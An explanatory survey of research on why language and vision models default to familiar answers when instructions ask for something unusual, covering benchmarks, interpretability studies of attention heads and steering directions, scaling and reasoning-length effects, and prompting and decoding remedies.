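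The 17.05% and 49.5% scores come from different pictures and questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. The main CounterCount test offered four possible answers, so a model could score about 25% by guessing. When the models had to supply the number themselves, they scored 46.8%. The researchers switched off reasoning for most of their tests, so some of the models may do better in ordinary use.

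Most of the errors in CounterCount were the familiar number, which the models gave for 39.1% of the altered images, compared with 11.4% for all other wrong numbers. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The best open model, Gemma-4-31B, got 64.6% of them right.

The models were much worse at noticing something missing than something extra. When a part was removed, for example by giving a four-legged animal three legs, the models gave the familiar number 64% to 67% of the time. When the researchers added parts, they did so 22% to 36% of the time.

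The picture seems to trigger the familiar answer more than the question does. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed accuracy. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Warning the models that some images had been altered and telling them to count only what they saw also raised it by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

This bias can also distort studies of image generation, since many of them use vision-language models as judges. A judge with this bias may accept a picture of ordinary ice when the prompt asked for something else. In preliminary tests for CF-World, Lei and colleagues found that Qwen sometimes gave high scores to pictures in which objects kept their normal appearance, so they told it to look for flaws. Cazzaniga had AI readers report where each clock hand pointed instead of the time, and a program classified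 the clocks from those positions.

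## What happens inside a model when an instruction conflicts with a prior?

A model that adds lettuce to a burger despite being told not to may have failed to work out what the instruction required, or it may have worked that out and still given lettuce a higher score. The output doesn't show which happened. Researchers can investigate this in open models by reading the activations during a run, altering them and checking whether the answer changes.

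### Interference behind a correct answer

Wang's study of temporary definitions adapts the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of printed words and are slower when a word spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. The "doctor" example from the first section contains a similar conflict. A glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete the phrase "a word related to 'doctor' is". The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a neutral word such as "class", while the competing completions, "forest" and the more familiar "hospital", stay the same.

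The score is the margin between the two answers:

margin = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, the margin averaged 16.64 across six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor". The interference is the difference, 8.61. These margins are logarithms, so the correct answer, "forest", was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" with the neutral words and still about 3,000 times as probable with "doctor".

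This example shows unusually strong interference. Wang tested 176 definitions, each with four phrasings, on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the 11 models, which means the familiar meaning typically divided the odds of the correct answer over its rival by about 4 to 15. In about a fifth of cases, the familiar word didn't reduce these odds at all.

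Interference was greater when the model's prior favoured the familiar rival more strongly for three of the four kinds of definition: arbitrary pairs (such as "doctor" and "forest"), words with several senses (such as "jaguar" defined as "car") and technical terms (such as "thread" defined as "process"). Each additional unit of log-odds in favour of the rival predicted 0.15 to 0.20 units more interference.

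The simple sum of log-odds in the first section predicts a much steeper relationship. If a definition added a fixed amount of support for "forest", each extra unit of prior support for "hospital" would reduce the margin by a full unit. The control explains part of the difference, because subtracting the result for a neutral word removes any advantage "hospital" has from simply being a more common word than "forest". Even so, such a shallow slope suggests that the definition weakens the old association as well as supporting the new answer.

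Antonyms were the exception. When a prompt defined "small" as "big", with "tiny" as the rival, the strength of the prior made no clear difference. Average interference was also lowest for antonyms, at 1.16. Wang notes that these prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word and all the others asked for "a word related to" it, so the wording may be responsible. Or people and models may already associate "small" with "big", in which case the familiar word would support both answers.

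### Restoring the lost margin

Wang next used activation patching to find which activations could restore the margin. This part of the study covers only antonym cases that had shown interference, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Suppose that the conflict prompt defines "small" as "big" and asks for a synonym of "small", while the neutral prompt does the same with "thing" in place of "small". Wang copied the residual stream at selected positions in one layer from the neutral run into the conflict run. The result is a recovery score:

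recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole margin. Wang patched three positions: the word being defined ("small"), the word "big" in the definition, and the later "small" in the question. Patching all three together gave average recoveries between 0.92 and 1.06. At the same layers, patching the best pair, always the two occurrences of "small", gave between 0.59 and 0.89.

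High recovery is partly expected, because the prompts differ only in the two occurrences of "small". Replacing their activations in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the words themselves, and the chosen layer was layer 2 or 3 in three of the five models. The position of "big" is more informative because the word is the same in both prompts, so its activations can differ only because of the words before it. Recovery improved when this position was patched as well, so the activations at "big" must carry some information about the word that "big" defines.

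To test this further, Wang kept the patches at the two occurrences of "small" but took the activation for "big" from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and its average was below zero for every model, meaning that the patch made the margin worse on average. The table shows how the two answers' logits changed in Gemma-2-2B.

| Source of the activation for the target word | Change in correct answer's logit | Change in rival's logit | Change in margin |
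|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| Different item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

The patch that failed reduced the rival's support more than the patch that worked, so anyone who measured only the rival would have picked the wrong one. Both patches also changed support for the correct answer; had that stayed the same, lowering the rival would have restored the margin. The same caution applies to the late-layer suppression of forbidden words that Rana observed, since a good alternative to the forbidden word might lose support too.

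Wang acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. The other item usually defined its word as something else, such as "hot", so its activation carried the wrong target. The correct answer may have lost support for that reason, rather than because the patch broke a link between "small" and "big". Separating the two explanations would require patching from an item with the same target word.

### Finding the layers that reflect the prior

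Wang's prompts state the answer, but many tasks require a model to work it out. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B three such tasks, similar to those McCoy and colleagues used on GPT-4. The model had to count repeated letters, decode messages in a shift cipher and form acronyms from the first letters of words.

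In one of Llama's cipher answers, the prior seems to override the correct decoding at the last step. The coded word was "jogjefm", and each letter had to move back one place in the alphabet. Llama correctly wrote the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then gave the decoded word as "infield" instead of "infidel".

To find where such a preference appears in the network, the researchers first measured the prior. They asked the model to guess the answer to a cipher question before it had seen the coded message, and recorded its logits for a large set of seven-letter words. They then supplied the message and applied the logit lens after every layer to get each layer's ranking of the same words. If a layer's ranking resembled the ranking from the blind guesses, they counted that layer as reflecting the prior.

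Most of the 32 layers showed a significant correlation with the prior either on nearly every question or on almost none. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that some layers don't focus on the prior, so it might be possible to separate the prior from knowledge of the correct answer. But their test detects even faint traces of the prior. With the 10,000 words in their example, a correlation of only about 0.02 would be significant. The pattern therefore shows where the prior is detectable, but little about how strongly each layer depends on it.

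### Did the model already have the information?

The researchers tried to get better answers from the same model in two ways. They either added the sentence "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt or fine-tuned the model, training the whole network or just a single layer. The table gives the accuracy on each task.

| | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
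| Prompt with the added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about any particular answer, so if it raises accuracy on counting from 11.5% to 49.2%, the model must have been able to count better than its ordinary answers suggested. The same is true of acronyms, though the sentence hardly helped with the cipher. It is less clear whether the sentence weakened the prior or just made the model work more carefully, because the reported results include no comparison with a sentence like "count carefully".

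The researchers fine-tuned the model on between 2,000 and 8,000 examples using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They kept every test answer out of the training examples. If the test included a row of 43 letters, for instance, the model had never trained on a row of 43, so it couldn't do well just by learning to output "43" more often.

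Before fine-tuning, the model was accurate mainly on common numbers such as multiples of ten. Afterwards, accuracy no longer peaked at those numbers and declined as the rows got longer, so the remaining errors depended on how hard the question was rather than how common the answer was. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues conclude from this that the model's activations already contained the information needed to answer correctly, and that the prior had led the model away from the correct answer.

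However, fine-tuning may have taught the model a procedure it hadn't mastered. Taking the first letter of each word is a simple rule, and a model that learns it from thousands of examples can apply it to new words. The researchers reply that fine-tuning helped much less with two tasks on which the prior should matter little, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a letter a given number of times. This is some evidence for their interpretation, but multiplication is also harder to learn than forming acronyms, so we would expect a smaller gain anyway.

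They also tried to read the answers from the activations with probes, the simple classifiers that Ramnauth and Scassellati used to detect forbidden concepts. The probes did well when the same answers could occur in training and testing, but accuracy fell to zero when the test answers were new. The researchers attribute this to the probes memorising answers. If they are right, the failure isn't evidence that the model lacks the information, but their conclusion still depends on the prompt and the fine-tuning. The "infidel" example is more direct evidence because the output contains the correct letters, but it is only one example.

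### Attention heads for memory and for the prompt

Earlier research tested how models respond when a false statement in the prompt contradicts a fact they have memorised. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. The more often a country appeared in that data, the more often the models gave the memorised capital instead of the one in the prompt.

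The researchers then looked for attention heads that favoured one answer over the other. They estimated how much each head contributed to the logits for "Warsaw" and "London", as Rana later did for the parts of each layer. One of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B consistently favoured the memorised capital. A head's value vectors determine what it contributes. When the researchers multiplied this head's value vectors by −0.7, answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

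A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect rather than just switching the head off. Strengthening the same head had a much weaker effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%. The head also promoted geographical words in general. On a broader set of facts, the same intervention reduced both memorised answers and answers from the prompt, and the model gave more answers that were neither. The head Yu and colleagues found therefore matters for capitals but isn't a general switch between memory and context.

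Groups of heads seem to transfer better. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes "memory heads" that retrieve the stored answer and "context heads" that retrieve the one in the prompt. Both are mostly in the middle and later layers. In the paper's account, information about the question reaches the final position first, and the two groups then add their competing answers there, creating the conflict.

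Jin and colleagues could push eight models towards either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt by setting the output of selected attention heads to zero. On questions about capitals, the average share of memorised answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7% when they removed heads that worked against memory. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 50.3% to 88.8% when they removed heads that worked against the prompt. Removing heads they had chosen using only questions about capitals also affected other questions, though not equally. In GPT-2 XL, memorised answers rose from 42% to 74% for official languages, but only from 42% to 53% for continents.

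Instructing the model in words worked far less well. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory reduced its memorised answers about capitals from 59.2% to 12.5%. This may reflect a limit of GPT-2 XL rather than of instructions, since its developers never trained it to follow them.

### How much of this is copying?

The false statement in these studies is also text that the model can copy. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) favoured the false answer, here "Google", over the true one in 96% of cases. Attention contributed more to this outcome than the feed-forward layers did. The attention heads that helped the true answer mostly did so by lowering the false answer's logit rather than raising the true answer's.

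Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They first had to repair the data, because GPT-2 Small's top answer without the redefinition was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original paper had reported that it was correct for all of them. With the repaired data, the main findings held for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer but not much larger than Pythia 6.9B, individual heads were far less specialised.

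They also replaced the repeated sentence with the question "What company developed iPhone?", and the logit for "Google" dropped markedly. So some of the earlier support for "Google" probably came from the model completing a repeated sentence the same way as before, which doesn't require understanding the word "redefine". Strengthening the heads identified in the original study also didn't work for topics that were rare in that study's data.

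Two more papers give reason to doubt that each head has a fixed function. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which memory heads and context heads could switch roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changed slightly. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) identifies heads involved in using words from the prompt even when the prompt doesn't contradict what the model knows. Heads that seem to resolve conflicts may therefore have a more general function.

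### One direction for choosing between prompt and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for what controls whether a model answers from the context or from its prior knowledge, rather than for individual heads. Their prompts contained a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. Given "The capital of France is London", the correct answer is "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model got both answers right.

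The model's middle layers seem to carry information about which source to use, and later layers use that information to retrieve the answer. When the researchers copied attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 from a run with the opposite instruction, the model switched answers. Yet "London" stayed improbable in the residual stream until after layer 24.

Minder and colleagues then tried to capture this choice in a single number. One can picture the residual stream as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They trained a direction in that space, u, so that swapping the stream's position along u between two runs would also swap their answers. To set the position by hand, they used this formula after layer 16:

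new stream = old stream − (u · old stream) u + c u

The subtraction removes the stream's component along u, and the last term replaces it with a chosen value, c. Setting c to 6 makes the model favour the answer in the prompt, and setting it to −6 makes it favour the memorised one. When the researchers removed the written instruction and set only c, the model got 83% of the pairs right, compared with 95% with the instruction and no intervention.

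The same direction also worked in the version of Llama that the researchers hadn't fine-tuned, with 73% of pairs correct and no examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore probably didn't create the mechanism from nothing. The base model got no pairs right without examples but did well with ten examples. The researchers found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

When Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues tried this method on their own tasks, however, it did not improve accuracy, which went from 11.5% to 9.5% on counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% on acronyms. Other settings of the method only lowered accuracy.

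The direction probably fails on these tasks because the prompt contains no answer to copy. The direction selects between a fact in memory and a fact in the prompt, but a row of 43 letters doesn't contain the number 43. Minder and colleagues report a similar limit in their arithmetic tests. Their models did better when the prompt stated the whole false result, such as (5+1)/2 = 7, than when it stated only 5+1 = 8 and left the division to the model. Nobody has tested whether this explains the failure on counting and acronyms.

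Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues also tried removing a direction that represents how common each token is in ordinary text. Accuracy on counting rose to 19.8%, but accuracy on acronyms fell to 6.7%. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) studies such a direction and finds that models rely on it heavily at the start of a passage, then much less as coherent text accumulates. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, one model kept relying on it, so how informative the text is matters more than its length. A preference for "hospital" after "doctor" is a different kind of prior from one based only on how common a token is, and it persisted in Wang's tests even though the glossary was clear.

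### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In all these studies, the familiar answer and the requested one can both gain support during the same run, and the output depends on their relative support. This is more consistent with competition between the two answers than with models failing to register the instruction. It also explains why the familiar answer can still interfere when the model answers correctly.

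Researchers agree less about which parts of the network determine the outcome. Ortu et al. and Jin et al. emphasise attention, whereas Rana found the largest difference between obeyed and violated prohibitions in the last layer's feed-forward part. This may be because the tasks differ. To answer "London" or "Google", a model has to use attention to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. With a prohibition, the only word to copy is the one the model should avoid.

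Burger orders contain both kinds of instruction. The model can copy the egg from "add a fried egg" into the recipe, but "no lettuce" mentions only the ingredient to leave out. The heads and directions that favour the prompt over memory might therefore help add the egg but do little to keep the lettuce out, or even make lettuce more likely. None of these studies compared additions and exclusions in the same model.

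The findings also come mostly from small models answering short prompts with a word or a number. Wang patched models of up to about 2 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues used one model with 8 billion, and the largest in Jin and colleagues' study had 13 billion. The specialised heads that were clear in Pythia 6.9B were much harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size, so differences in architecture or training probably also limit how far the findings generalise.

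## Do larger models and reasoning models override priors better?

A larger model tends to follow instructions better than a smaller one, but it can also learn associations more firmly. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which a tenfold increase in a model's size led it to memorise roughly 19% more of its training data. The evidence so far is mixed. The reasoning model o3 had the highest overall score on Inverse IFEval, but newer image models were no less likely than older ones to draw clocks at 10:10 by default.

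The sum of log-odds from the first section shows why it is hard to predict which effect will be larger. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Prior probability of lettuce | Prior log-odds | Effect of "no lettuce" | Probability after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.90 | 2.20 | −3 | 0.31 |
| Medium | 0.999 | 6.91 | −5 | 0.87 |
| Large | 0.999 | 6.91 | −9 | 0.11 |

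The instruction affects the medium model more than the small one, but the medium model still adds lettuce far more often because its prior has grown even more. In the large model, the instruction's effect catches up with the prior. Testing only the small and medium models would suggest that scale makes the problem worse.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran it, received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Three of the winning tasks gave an instruction that conflicted with a strong prior. Each question had two possible answers, and the one the model gave the higher probability counted as its choice, so guessing would score 50%. People who checked a sample of the questions agreed with every expected answer.

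In the Memo Trap task, models must give a well-known saying an unusual ending. For example, a model told to write a quote that ends in "heavy" is given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow" and should continue with "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger.

In the Redefine task, the prompt gives a symbol or word a new meaning. For example, the model must give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462, so the correct answer is 4 instead of 3. The largest model in every model family did worse than the smallest, and more than half of the families ended at or below 50% accuracy.

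Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually repeated the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. Exact copying declined more steeply with size in two model families that developers had trained further using human ratings, although this training should have helped the models follow instructions. Perhaps raters had rewarded correct spelling. Anthropic's models, one of the two families, may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on dialogue and the prompts didn't use that format.

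### Which trends turned upward?

*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the same tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. As the models got larger, accuracy fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on the three tasks described above.

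| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |

As models got larger, accuracy on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction fell and then rose, but accuracy on Redefine did not turn upward. Even on the first two tasks, the largest model was still less accurate than the smallest.

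The smallest model's scores are harder to interpret, though. It did little better than guessing on Memo Trap, and a model that hasn't memorised a saying has no prior to override. Its developers also trained it on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the drop from the first column to the second reflects more training text as well as more parameters.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as reciting the familiar saying. In their account, small models can't do either task, so they guess; medium models do the distractor task; and large models can ignore it and do the real one. This explanation fits Memo Trap reasonably well but not Resisting Correction, where the smallest model scored 92.6% and so was clearly not guessing.

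GPT-4 also reversed some of the declines. McKenzie and colleagues obtained its results on five of the contest's tasks, and it did well on three that they attribute to causes other than a strong prior. Of the three tasks above, only Memo Trap was among the five, and GPT-4 scored below 50% on it, lower than every GPT-3 model. The recovery was therefore weakest on the kind of task most like the burger order, at least in models from that period.

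### Examples that contradict the meaning of words

Larger models did better in a different kind of conflict. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave models prompts containing labelled examples, such as reviews marked "positive" or "negative", then asked them to label a new one. Some prompts reversed all the labels, so every favourable review was marked "negative". Answers were still scored by the ordinary meaning of the labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score well below 50%.

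The prompts contained 16 examples of each label, and the results cover six datasets. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with reversed labels. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. Small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models, including one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than about 50%, so the examples weakened the labels' usual meanings without reversing them.

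The number of examples may explain part of the difference from Memo Trap, but not all of it. Thirty-two examples provide much more evidence than one instruction, and even a single example raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on Redefine from 44.1% to 69.1%. However, McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples with some models. On Memo Trap, examples helped Anthropic's models at every size, but the larger ones still did worse than the smaller ones. Another possible reason is that one rule reverses all the labels, whereas each saying in Memo Trap has its own memorised ending.

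Lu and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google trained further on tasks written as instructions. With all the labels reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's never fell below the level of guessing. Weaker learning from examples doesn't explain this difference, because when the researchers replaced the labels with the meaningless "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 percentage points. They conclude that instruction tuning improved learning from examples but strengthened the models' reliance on the meanings of labels even more.

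This may not hold for all instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The prompts never told the models to reverse the labels, so a model that called a favourable review "positive" failed to follow the pattern in the examples rather than an explicit instruction.

### How written reasoning can help or hurt

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps influence the answer just as any earlier text does. Suppose a model is writing a burger recipe and its reasoning includes, "The customer doesn't want lettuce, so the toppings are cheese and onion." The model can then copy those toppings into the recipe, which is easier than avoiding the word "lettuce". But if it writes, "This is a classic burger," lettuce becomes more likely.

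Wei and colleagues' results show how much the form of the reasoning matters. The table gives the largest PaLM model's accuracy under four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Memo Trap | Redefine | Resisting Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 40.2% | 44.1% | 82.7% |
| One example with its answer | 65.9% | 65.3% | 98.3% |
| The same example with written reasoning | 82.5% | 71.4% | 98.4% |
| "Let's think step by step", with no example | 0.3% | 17.0% | 19.2% |

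Adding reasoning to the example helped most on Memo Trap. In the tasks where this prompt lowered accuracy, the models often wrote no reasoning. They also had to write an answer that exactly matched the expected one, whereas under the ordinary prompt they only had to prefer one of two options. The very low scores in the last row therefore don't mean that reasoning strengthened the prior.

Unlike PaLM, OpenAI's o1-preview was trained specifically to reason. McCoy and colleagues found that it was much better than its predecessors at unusual versions of common tasks. Earlier models were far better at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters, but o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. It used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version, though. The more common task may have interfered even when the answer was correct, or finding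 second letters may take more work.

The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded rot-13 and the rare 12-letter cipher equally well when the answers were highly probable sentences, but did worse on the 12-letter cipher when they were less probable.

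McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations for why reasoning might not remove the effect of probability. The model generates its reasoning one token at a time, so the reasoning may also be biased towards probable text. The model may also be more likely to produce a line of reasoning because it leads to a more plausible answer. They couldn't check either explanation, because OpenAI reported how many tokens the model had used but kept the reasoning hidden.

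### Familiar puzzles with altered conditions

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning of several models and showed how they can solve a familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles based on well-known ones. One puzzle resembles the rabbit-breeding problem that introduces the Fibonacci numbers, except that the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

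Some of the models let users switch extended reasoning on or off. The table shows their accuracy on the altered puzzles.

| Model | Extended reasoning off | Extended reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in both settings, so the comparison is between shorter and longer reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well either way, which shows that longer reasoning doesn't always hurt. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored higher (38.4%) than the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (30.2%).

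Jang and colleagues had a language model check whether the opening of each Qwen3-32B response reflected the altered puzzle's conditions. The opening did so in 96% of responses with extended reasoning and 84% without. Among those responses, accuracy was 38% with extended reasoning and 74% without. If the checks are reliable, responses often took the altered condition into account at first and then dropped it.

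To test the effect of reasoning length directly, the researchers cut Qwen3-32B off early and made it answer. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on 34 altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. Since the model and problems were the same, the reasoning beyond the limit probably caused some of the mistakes. But the same limit lowered accuracy on the original AIME problems from 72.8% to 28.7%, so it would be a poor setting for ordinary use.

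Some of the errors may be due to ambiguity, because a reader could reasonably mistake an odd version of a famous problem for a typo. Jang and colleagues therefore added hints telling the model that there were no typos and that it should follow the problem as written. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint. These gains are uncertain because there were so few problems, and most answers were still wrong.

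### When models reason for longer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning length in nine models. In some experiments, they told the models how much to reason. In others, they let the models decide and compared shorter and longer responses to the same question.

Some questions borrowed the wording of famous paradoxes but had trivial answers. For example, one described a room in which two people probably share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate on these questions as they reasoned for longer. In their reasoning, they often identified the paradox and then applied its usual complicated solution.

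When the researchers told the models how much to reason, adding irrelevant mathematical statements to these questions tended to make the answers more accurate, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues think the additions made the paradox harder to recognise. Irrelevant material would normally make a question harder, so the improvement is good evidence that the familiar wording caused errors.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct prior. In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits, with no sample grades to learn from. Study time correlated most strongly with real grades, at 0.73. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on study time. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress, which correlated less with grades, and became less accurate.

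The grade results varied between models. When told how much to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also got worse with longer reasoning, but Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend. When the models chose how much to reason, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini clearly got worse. Showing the models 8 or 16 example students with their actual grades made all of them more accurate and removed most of the harm from longer reasoning.

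Longer reasoning had little effect on the old Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. This suggests that it doesn't strengthen every prior, and that a task larger models find harder doesn't necessarily get harder with longer reasoning.

### Results from 2026

More recent models still fall back on familiar kinds of problem, though some do so much less than others. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on questions that sound like riddles but have no trick. An invented example of such an imitation is "A man lives on the tenth floor and takes the lift down every morning. How does he reach the ground floor?" The models answered as if the question had a trick in 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and 49.7% with imitations. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the large majority of the imitations literally, while each of the other eight models answered more than a third of them as if they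 had a trick.

In *BrainBench* (2026), the prompt leaves the unusual condition unstated. For example, walking to a nearby car wash seems sensible if one forgets that the car has to come too. Models averaged 40% on questions of this kind. The paper argues that they know a car must be present at a car wash but fail to use that knowledge. Because these questions test whether a model can infer the condition, they are weaker evidence about explicit instructions than the infertile rabbit example.

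More reasoning would help in some cases. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models that had learned to reason from other models' responses. One question was 6 + 3 in base 7, where the familiar answer is 9 but the correct one is 12. On such questions, the models did better when they went back and checked their steps, but by default they reasoned too little. On simple factual questions, they reasoned at length when a shorter response would have been more accurate. Their approach depended partly on irrelevant wording. Making a response begin with "Let" or "To" could change the length and accuracy of the reasoning that followed for the same question.

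## Which methods help a model depart from its default?

An instruction fails when its effect in the log-odds sum from the first section is too small to outweigh the prior. A remedy can strengthen that effect, weaken the prior, or catch the failures afterwards. Weakening the prior risks losing defaults that users want, since most people who order a burger want the usual toppings.

The methods also require different kinds of access to the model.

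| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, or adding examples | The prompt | Nothing beyond ordinary use |
| Contrastive decoding | How the program scores each token | Logits from two runs of the model |
| Steering | The residual stream | Access to the model's activations |
| Further training | The weights | Training data, computing time and access to the weights |
| Checking and retrying | Which outputs reach the user | A reliable check and time for extra attempts |

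### Wording the request

The advice to describe the wanted result instead of forbidding the usual one has some experimental support. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words and phrased the requirement in several ways. Across 11 models, answers had the right length 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

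Negation can't be the whole explanation, though. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the positive version, with a 50.1% success rate. In a follow-up with nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered the success rate from 54.9% to 36.7%, almost as much as the "avoid" wording did. The wordings that contained the phrase "exactly N words" all came within 7 percentage points of the original, and the rest all did worse. Using a familiar phrase may therefore matter more than wording the instruction positively.

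All these wordings gave the model the same information, so the study didn't test how much the extra information in "only cheese and onion" helps compared with "no lettuce". *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Models met requirements that went against usual programming practice 9.3 percentage points less often than requirements that fitted it, and "use X" appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y". The paper suggests, as an untested idea, spelling out the steps for the replacement.

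The evidence is stronger for giving the model an example. A single example made the largest PaLM model much more accurate on Memo Trap, and a reference drawing roughly doubled the success rate in Cazzaniga's clock tests. Adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" greatly improved one small model's performance on counting and acronym tasks but hardly helped with a cipher. Verbalized Sampling is better suited to users who want varied outputs than to those who want a particular atypical one.

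Rana suggests not naming the forbidden word. This advice is plausible but still unproven, because even a description activated the concept in Ramnauth and Scassellati's white bear tests. A description can also exclude too much, since "no leafy greens" rules out rocket and spinach as well as lettuce.

Changing the wording of one request leaves the model's prior intact for everyone else, but it can make that one answer worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested bans on features such as commas, bullet points and the word "the", and analysed three small open models in detail. The models obeyed most of these bans more than 90% of the time, but the answers that obeyed them were much less helpful. Perhaps the models rely on these features to organise an explanation. Lettuce doesn't play that role in a recipe, so banning it should do less damage.

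### Amplifying the instruction during decoding

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for every token, once with the full prompt and once with the instruction weakened or removed. The program then scores each token like this:

score = (1 + a) × logit with the instruction − a × logit without it

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding. In this invented example, a is 0.5 and the instruction is "no lettuce".

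| Token | Logit with the instruction | Logit without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lettuce | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 |
| avocado | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.0 |

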